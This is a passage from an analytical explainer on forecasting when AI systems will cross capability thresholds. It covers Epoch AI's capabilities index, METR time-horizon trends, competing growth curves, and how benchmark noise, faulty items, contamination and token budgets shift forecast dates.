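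| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI needed for 50% | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| ECI needed for 90% | 172.9 | 155.9 |

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models passed 145.4 in April 2025, which is the expected date of a 50% score on both tests. The line passed 155.9 in early January 2026 but does not reach 172.9 until mid-March 2027, so the two 90% dates are 14 months apart. Rounding the slope to 0.08 could by itself move the WeirdML date by about six weeks either way.

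Real scores scatter widely around these expected values. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 mini both had an ECI of about 140 in the settings tested, but scored 60% and 78% on a practice version of a US mathematics competition. Part of the scatter comes from specialization. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the equation implied on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than implied on GeoBench, which uses images. Where such differences matter, the paper suggests that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better.

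Composite indices are also less reliable for new benchmarks. If nearly all models score close to zero on a test, their scores provide little information about its difficulty, and the fit tends to overestimate it. A crossing date based on that overestimate will be too late. This makes an index less useful when a single benchmark's own trend is least informative.

The forecaster also has to undo some rescaling. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index converts scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest possible score counts as 1. The first version of the mathematics test FrontierMath had faults in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest possible score is 57%. An expected score of 90% on the rescaled test is therefore 51% on the original.

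### Did the trend predict the crossing of 174?

Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5 when it came out on 9 June 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining the remaining 11.5 points would take 0.82 years, so a line through that last score would reach 174 in early April 2027. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

Extending the fitted line is usually better than starting from the latest record, which may reflect luck. The choice hardly matters here, because the fitted line passes only half a point below Fable 5 and reaches 174 in mid-April, less than two weeks later than a forecast that starts from the record. Both forecasts were about five months too late.

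Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new record-setting model combines the uncertainty in the fitted trend line with the scatter of past models around it. On 9 November the line was at 167.9 and the interval ran from 164.4 to 173.9, so Fable 5.2 was just above the top. If the interval is read as a forecast of dates, its top reaches 174 on about 11 November 2026, and its bottom would reach 174 in August 2027 if it kept rising at the same pace. One result at the edge of a 90% interval is surprising, but it is weak evidence that the trend has changed. The interval also describes a single new model, and when companies release several in a few months, the best of them is more likely to land near the top.

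The comparison is also weakened because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as data arrive. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift even when nobody has tested it again. Fable 5 had an ECI of 161.0 in an earlier version of the data, 1.5 points below its September value, a difference equal to more than five weeks of progress. The set of tests has also grown, from 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, to 59 by September.

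Epoch AI has also switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best fit. The September trend analysis still used resampled versions of the data, so the switch probably came later, but it is unclear whether it came before or after Fable 5.2's release.

By December, the ECI scores of several older models had changed. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model a score of 152, up from 150.0 in September. It also shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one point higher, GPT-5 Pro slightly higher and Gemini 3 Pro unchanged. The best score of any model in the December figures is 173, so none has crossed 174.

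The November score of 174 and the 167.9 on the September line therefore probably come from different versions of the index. Shifts of up to 2 points would explain at most a third of the 6-point gap. But the four models with known shifts are all fairly close to the anchor at 150, and models far above it could have moved further. A forecaster could settle this by refitting the line to the older models' November values and comparing Fable 5.2 with the new line. Until someone does, it is safer to say that Fable 5.2 came early than to say it came five months early.

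### How the choice of breakpoint changes a date

The 14-point trend starts in September 2024 because Epoch AI treats reasoning models separately. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the evidence for doing so. It examined four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of the 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index made from WeirdML alone.

For each measure, the report compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It backtested each curve repeatedly, starting with the early data and adding one data point each time, and judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

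On three of the four measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then progress two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so the report does not settle on an exact growth rate. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's tight limits (five attempts and no outside tools) may also have kept recent training from helping much. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be weaker in other fields.

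Earlier work put the break at a different date, April 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a program to find that date and estimated that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. The same program detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so the result is only suggestive. Epoch AI also used April 2024 in an analysis of data going back to December 2021, and found gains of about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after.

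The table shows what each choice implies for two thresholds, starting from Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026. The single line connects GPT-4 to Fable 5.

| Trend | Points a year | ECI 174 | ECI 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break at April 2024 | 15 | March 2027 | December 2028 |
| Reasoning models only | 14 | April 2027 | February 2029 |
| Single line since GPT-4 | 11 | June 2027 | October 2029 |
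| Non-reasoning models only | 6 | May 2028 | September 2032 |

The exact position of a break in 2024 has little effect on the forecast, but ignoring the break pushes the forecast date for a distant threshold back by most of a year. Missing a break while it is happening causes a much larger error. The trend line for non-reasoning models was at 132.4 at the start of September 2024, and at 6 points a year it would have reached 150 in the middle of 2027, but GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025.

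None of these choices would have forecast 174 for November 2026. Even the steepest line to Fable 5 from an earlier record, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, rises 18 points a year and reaches 174 in late January 2027. Fable 5.2's result could be a new break in the trend, a lucky release or a side effect of re-estimation, and we will need several more record-setting models to tell which.

### Does the index have equal units?

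All of these forecasts extend a straight line, which seems to assume that every point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. One could object that no scale of AI capability has equal units, and that the ECI only appears to have them because of its equation.

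On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. The logistic function makes these two gains equal, and nobody has measured whether they require equal improvements. Another S-shaped function might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but with different distances between them. The equation also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching it. Without that assumption, the scores support little more than a ranking. IQ has the same problem, since it is hard to say what it would mean for the step from 85 to 100 to equal the step from 130 to 145.

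Some of the acceleration in 2024 could also come from a change in the tests. Researchers write benchmarks to separate the best systems of the day, and many recent ones test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, at which reasoning models are especially good. WeirdML, whose tasks stayed the same throughout, shows no acceleration, which is consistent with both this explanation and Epoch AI's.

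The points of an index don't need to be equal when the forecast target is itself a value of the index. Epoch AI will publish the ECI's value, so the question of when it will reach 174 has an answer either way. The forecast only requires that the published number keep rising as it has before, which a backtest can check.

The choice of scale still affects the forecast. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If a forecaster replaces the ECI with a number that doubles every 5 points and equals 1 for GPT-5, Fable 5 scores 5.6 and the threshold of 174 becomes 27.9. A straight line through GPT-5 and Fable 5 reaches the threshold in March 2027 on the ECI and in June 2030 on the new scale. Both scales rank every model in the same order, so a forecaster cannot use the ranking to choose between the two lines.

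Past predictions support drawing the trend line on the ECI. The record on that index rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 in the next 10 months. On the doubling scale, it rose by 0.8 and then by 4.6, so a straight line would have failed badly. This reason for using the ECI holds even if its units are not equal in any deeper sense. The objection that they may be unequal applies more strongly to claims such as "progress has doubled in speed", which concern the size of the units rather than a date.

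Revisions are the greater practical risk for a target on the index. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December. If Epoch AI changes the method or the benchmarks, the latest official figures count, and the person who resolves the question may adjust them if their meaning has changed. Traders are therefore partly betting on how Epoch AI will re-estimate the scores. At one point, their median forecast was about 174, some 4 points above the year-end value on Epoch AI's September trend line, and they still gave a 28% chance to a final score below 170.

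A forecaster who wants to predict only progress can specify a fixed set of benchmarks and a fixed version of the fitting code, which Epoch AI publishes. A simpler option is to set the target relative to a named model, such as 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5, and take both values from the same version of the index. A shift that moves both models equally then doesn't affect the outcome, but a change that stretches the scale between them still does.

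## How are task-length trends projected, and when might they bend?

METR publishes the best-known estimates of the 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI system completes half the time. Its estimates for frontier models have risen in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale since 2019. A forecaster extends that line until it reaches the chosen task length, so the forecast date depends on how METR estimates each point and on whether the line stays straight.

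### How METR estimates a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first step is to measure how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses an expert's estimate. The people it hires know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new employee, not for somebody who already knows the code.

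An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time t as the input:

logit(p) = α − β · log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success, α is higher for more capable systems, and β is the amount by which the logit falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon h50 is the length at which the logit is zero. The logit of 80% is 1.39, so the two usual horizons are

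log2(h50) = α/β

log2(h80) = (α − 1.39)/β

For example, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original results for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These lengths are 2.45 doublings apart, so β is 1.39/2.45, or 0.57. With this β, the curve gives GPT-5 an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 26% for an eight-hour task and 9% for a 40-hour task.

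The 50% chance is an average across tasks of a given length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

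The last step is the trend. METR takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log2(h50) = a + b · (release date)

The frontier horizon's doubling time is 1/b. The table shows some of the points. The first five are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

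| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the example because METR had changed the tasks. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in a little over 11 months, or 3.6 doublings of about 3.2 months each. A trend based on only two releases can mislead, so METR bases its trend line on all the record-setting models in a period. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

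### The trend in November 2026

By May 2026 the test was too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, it published results from TH2, a new suite with much longer tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research.

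*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year. The human times in the new task suite are mostly estimates, so the horizon's length is less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests several ways of treating human times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in each case.

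### From a working week to a working month

Suppose the target is a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and the frontier is now at 40 hours.

- Number of doublings: log2(167/40) = 2.06
- Wait: 2.06 × 3.6 months = 7.4 months

Counting from METR's update, the trend line reaches tasks that take a working month in early July 2027. The 89-day doubling time would move that date to late May, and the 131-day doubling time would move it to mid-August. All three dates are well ahead of METR's original forecast, made in March 2025, that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

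METR's trend line uses model release dates. If the 40-hour model came out two months before the update, the forecast release date of the 167-hour model also moves two months earlier. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and sometimes publishes much later, so a resolution rule that requires a published estimate will give a later date than one that uses the release date.

The required success rate matters more. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 2.45 doublings below its 50% horizon. If the gap is the same for current models, an 80% horizon of one working month is 4.5 doublings away. That would take 16 months and move the date to March 2028.

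### Work that is hard to mark

The time horizon covers tasks that a program can score. METR's update also included a few tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

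That is progress, but forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from a change from one verbal grade to another. The pattern fits Epoch AI's caution that the recent acceleration may be weaker where answers are hard to check.

The gap is wider for ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, for the same models. Naam derived those estimates from ECI scores, so some of the gap could come from the conversion.

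A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on company work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail METR's trend by about 18 months. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would mean the lag is getting longer. The lag doesn't affect forecasts that resolve on METR's own tasks, but it matters to anyone who reads "one working month" as a description of what AI can do in an office.

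### Exponential, sigmoid or faster than exponential?

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that the horizon grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month. In March 2025 METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve because it sees no sign of slowing and because, as with single benchmarks, early data provide almost no information about the ceiling.

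Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted the logistic curve anyway. They used METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

h(t) = γ · σ(δ1 · t + δ2)

Here γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. This curve is a sigmoid, and its inflection point is where the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' best fit puts that point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the fit. They concluded that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

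Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this gap overstates the evidence for the sigmoid. Both figures measure fit to the same data that produced the curves, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues also minimized errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in the horizon's logarithm. With errors measured in minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the squared error, while missing a five-minute horizon by a factor of two adds only 25. The newest models therefore dominate the sigmoid fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

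Later measurements are a better test of the simple sigmoid, and they contradict it. The models released just before and after the supposed inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in METR's original data. A simple sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so this one must level off at about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above that ceiling. A horizon of one working week is more than ten times the ceiling.

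Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

Each component follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. At the seven-month pace, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have grown from just under three hours to about six by July. The reasoning component was then about halfway to its limit and the base component was well past its midpoint, so the model allows roughly one more doubling, to 12 or 13 hours. One working week is about three times that, a gap probably too large for a change of tasks to explain.

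The model's broader idea could still be right. Growth that looks like one smooth exponential may consist of successive technologies, each taking off as the previous one levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that in a simplified version, which multiplies several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, growth is exponential at first, slows at each inflection point and stops after the last. On this view, a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that developers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues presented their work as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also consider plausible.

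Extrapolating the full 2019–2025 exponential trend also underestimated the 2026 results. Cotra calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's update that November put the frontier at about twice that. Growth has remained consistent with an exponential so far, but with a steeper slope than the full history implied.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, allowed for faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One argument for such a curve is that a system able to do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before AI systems got that far.

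Early evidence went against *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential projection. A commenter on tdo's post read it as implying an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August of that year.

Growth has sped up since 2019, with shorter doubling times in recent periods. A single speed-up, such as one from the arrival of reasoning models, explains this about as well as a doubling time that keeps shrinking. If the doubling time were still shrinking, it should have been shorter in November 2026 than the 89 days that METR found in January for the period since 2024. Instead, it was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they only weakly favour a single speed-up.

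### When might the trend bend?

One reason to expect a slowdown is that companies have limited computing power for training. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a computer rewards correct answers. While this uses a small share of a company's computing power, the company can expand it much faster than its total grows. If the share starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% after two years, and reinforcement learning can then grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January estimates, uses this argument to predict a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures do not show this slowdown yet, but most of the predicted period is still to come.

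The table shows how the date a threshold is crossed depends on the shape of the curve. Waits are in months, starting from a task length of 40 hours in November 2026. The slower pace is the 196-day doubling time, and the 10% in the second row is illustrative.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3.6 months | 7 | 20 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 7 | 16 |
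| Slower pace after one more doubling | 10 | 33 |
| Slower pace at once | 13 | 36 |

The exponential and the faster curve reach a working month less than two weeks apart, before rounding. A forecaster can therefore predict a threshold two doublings away without deciding whether growth is faster than exponential, but a slowdown would still make a large difference. Compared with the exponential, the faster curve reaches a working year four months earlier, and an immediate slowdown reaches it 16 months later. The faster curve, in the second row, cannot continue for ever, since its doublings would reach an infinite horizon in November 2029.

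Everyone in this dispute can agree that exponential growth must end. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that knowing this says little about when. One crude way to estimate the timing is to treat the present as a random moment in the trend's life. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is then

P = T/(T + t)

The overall exponential trend has lasted 7.8 years, since GPT-2, so the formula gives it a 93% chance of continuing for another 7.4 months. The faster pace has lasted only about three years, so its chance of continuing is about 83% for those 7.4 months and about 64% for the 20 months until it reaches tasks that take a working year. The formula ignores causes, and the argument about reinforcement learning is a reason to lower these estimates. But anyone confident that the trend will bend before July 2027 needs evidence about causes.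 It was equally true in 2019 that no exponential lasts forever, and the trend has continued since.

### Are equal multiples equal steps?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f of it:

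logit(p) = α − β · f(log2(t))

The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can never fall, but its slope is otherwise fitted to the data. All the systems share the same f and β, so f converts human time into difficulty for AI.

The fitted function is nearly straight over most of the range, but it is nearly flat from about two to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

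Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty, lets related tasks resemble each other and accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to end the same way. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

To check that the extra flexibility did not merely fit noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both new models had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

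The re-analysis gives a reason to trust the exponential trend. The spline model estimates each system's ability α, and after rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart has in effect tracked a general ability that rises steadily over time.

A forecast of the date for month-long tasks also needs f at 167 hours, and the longest tasks in the data take about 30. At the 50% horizon, f(log2(h50)) equals α/β, so

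growth of log2(h50) per month = (growth of α/β per month) / (slope of f)

If ability keeps rising at the same speed and f keeps its slope, AI systems will reach the working month in 7.4 months. If f is twice as steep between 40 and 167 hours, they will take about 15 months, and METR's line will bend even though the systems are improving as fast as before. If f is half as steep, they will take less than four months, and growth will look faster than exponential without any acceleration in ability.

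Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight pattern will continue for longer tasks. A forecaster could check whether it does by fitting f to TH2, which includes tasks much longer than 30 hours.

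## How far can noise in a test move the date?

A measured score depends partly on luck and partly on how somebody ran the test. The slope of the trend converts an error in the score into an error in the date:

error in date ≈ error in score / slope of the trend

On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing faults in real software, the top score rose from 71.7% to 80.9% during 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is 0.77 points a month. The test has 500 items. If a model passes each item independently with probability p, the standard error of its score is

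√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 1.8 percentage points

Dividing by 0.77 gives 2.3 months. A 95% interval extends about twice as far, or four and a half months either way.

The same kind of error moves the date much less when scores are rising faster. OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, has 361 items and a standard error of 2.3 points at its year-end score of 72.6%. The top score rose by 48 points in 2025, so an error of 2.3 points moves the date by only 18 days.

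The error in time grows as a curve flattens. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% has a slope of k · s(1 − s), where s is the score as a fraction. The sampling error in time is therefore

√(s(1 − s)/n) / (k · s(1 − s)) = 1/(k · √(n · s(1 − s)))

Sampling error shrinks near the top of the scale, but the slope of the score curve shrinks faster, so the error in the date grows. Some errors don't shrink at all, such as a 2-point score difference between two testers' software. The table assumes a 500-item test and a curve that rises 0.77 points a month at 80%.

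| Score | Rise per month | Sampling error | Sampling error in time | A fixed 2-point error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.9 months | 1.7 months |
| 80% | 0.77 points | 1.8 points | 2.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 90% | 0.43 points | 1.3 points | 3.1 months | 4.6 months |
| 95% | 0.23 points | 1.0 point | 4.3 months | 8.8 months |

The rule also treats the slope as known, so it understates the effect of noise when there are few scores. A straight line through 71.7% and 80.9%, a year apart, reaches 90% after another 11.9 months. If luck had raised the second score by one point, the projection would start higher and rise faster, reaching 90% after 9.5 months. That is a shift of 2.4 months, while the rule predicts 1.3.

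### Few items and few runs

The sampling formula treats the 500 items as a random draw from a larger pool of similar problems. That suits a forecaster who wants to know how well models fix software bugs in general. But a resolution rule usually refers to the same 500 items every time. An unlucky draw of hard items lowers every model's score, so the trend already reflects it and the forecast date barely moves.

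The remaining noise comes from models behaving differently each time they attempt the same items. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified items by three models in two agent set-ups. A model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. At the 2025 pace, 1.5 points is two months of progress and 6.0 points is almost eight.

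Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per item, since averaging four runs halves this noise. Detecting small differences between models takes more runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Some tests are so small that one item can noticeably shift the forecast date. RE-Bench has seven research tasks, and its top score at the end of 2025, 1.13, came from five of them. If a model improves by 0.5 on one of five tasks, its average rises by 0.1, which was more than two months of progress in 2025.

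### Do faulty items set the ceiling?

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that OpenAI's model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 82 of the items (59.4%). Most of these had tests that require details the task never mentions. For instance, one test requires a particular function name, so a correct solution fails if it uses any other.

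The 82 items make up 16% of the test. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 84%, so no model would ever reach 90%. Other evidence suggested a higher ceiling. Epoch AI cited analyses estimating that 5% to 10% of the items were faulty, and in its own runs at least one model had solved 87% of the items.

Six weeks after OpenAI published the audit on 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if all of that model's failures were on the 82 faulty items, it would still have passed about 51 of them. A model can pass such an item by guessing the unstated requirement or by remembering it from training. A forecaster who had set the maximum score at 100% minus the faulty share would have ruled out a crossing that happened within weeks.

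SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, has the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, well above the 70% that would be the maximum if models failed every broken task. Some faults can raise scores, and human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests lenient enough to pass an incomplete solution.

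The share of items that at least one model has solved is a safer guide to the ceiling, but it is only a lower bound. On SWE-bench Verified, that share was 87%, and the top score later reached 95%.

### Prompts, agent software and computing budgets

Differences in elicitation can be far larger than sampling error. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for the same threshold on SWE-bench Verified differed by 22 months between a simple set-up and the best public ones. More runs don't correct for a weak set-up, because it lowers the score on every run. Mixing set-ups is also risky, because switching to more elaborate agents partway through the data makes the fitted slope too steep, as adding tools did on Humanity's Last Exam.

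The computing budget affects both the level and the slope. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* tested models with different limits on the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) they could use per task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On cybersecurity tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the frontier's 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours.

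That increase is 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with the lower limit, so a forecaster who used that limit would date a 14-hour horizon about 13 months too late. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit. If horizons double every 4.7 months with the lower limit, they double every 2.9 months with the higher one, and a threshold four doublings away would take 12 months to reach instead of 19.

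The slope changes because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. As frontier models get better at long tasks, a limit that once had little effect can flatten the measured trend even if the models are improving as fast as before. But the effect depends on the kind of task. On HealthBench, a medical test, extra tokens did not help once models had their usual token budget.

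### Leaked items, targeted training and missing scores

Companies train models on large amounts of public text and code, which may include a test's answers. To look for such leaks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each item for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some items. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one item given only its identifier.

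The effect of leaks on scores is harder to measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that its audit had classed as almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that was in the software's release notes but not in the task description. Those 31 items are worth 6.2 points, or eight months of progress at the 2025 pace. This is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the model may have guessed some of the answers, and leaks may also have helped it on ordinary items.

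Companies can also train for a test without seeing its answers. Epoch AI notes that many of them optimize for SWE-bench Verified and that Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its time horizons, METR points out that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. Nobody has quantified how much this raises scores.

Leaked test questions and targeted training need not make a forecast of the published score less accurate, because the past trend already includes their effects. They do make it less accurate when those effects change, for example when companies begin competing on a test or lose interest in it. They also make crossing the threshold poor evidence that models have the ability it was meant to represent.

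A missing score can make a crossing appear later than it was, but never earlier. Gemini 3 Pro held the RE-Bench record of 1.13, but Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten it if tested. After publishing its review, Epoch AI revised its year-end OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, a difference of about seven weeks of progress. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, so a later OpenAI record might never have appeared in the data.

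### Luck in the record

The frontier score is the best of many noisy scores, so it is too high on average and crosses thresholds too early. Suppose five models each have a true score of 80%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Each has a 9% chance of scoring 82% or more in a single run, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 38%. The best of the five scores averages 81.7%. At a growth rate of 0.77 points a month, that puts the record 2.3 months ahead of the models' true score. With ten models, it is three months ahead.

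A lucky crossing also stands even if the model scores 79% on a second run, because a running record never falls.

This bias matters less for the forecast if it stays constant. If the number of models and the noise are the same each year, luck raises the whole frontier by the same amount, and a line through past records still gives a fair forecast of future records. But if the number of competing models rises from five to ten, the frontier gains another 0.6 points without any improvement in the models. A resolution rule can halve the bias by requiring the average of four runs.

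### Errors in time horizons

Errors in time horizons are best expressed as factors, and the rule becomes

error in date ≈ log2(error factor) × doubling time

METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of the interval is 4.3 times the bottom, or 2.1 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is nine months of progress.

Before METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for the same model was even less certain, with an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes, or 15 months of progress. Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the limit of what even the larger set could measure, and its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours also spans more than 15 months of progress. METR says that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them. Even so, it sees little point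 in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

METR calculates these intervals by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts, so they reflect chance variation in both. They leave out errors in the human times and in the assumed shape of the success curve. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated how much such choices matter. The last column of the table converts those estimates into shifts in a crossing date, assuming one doubling every 131 days.

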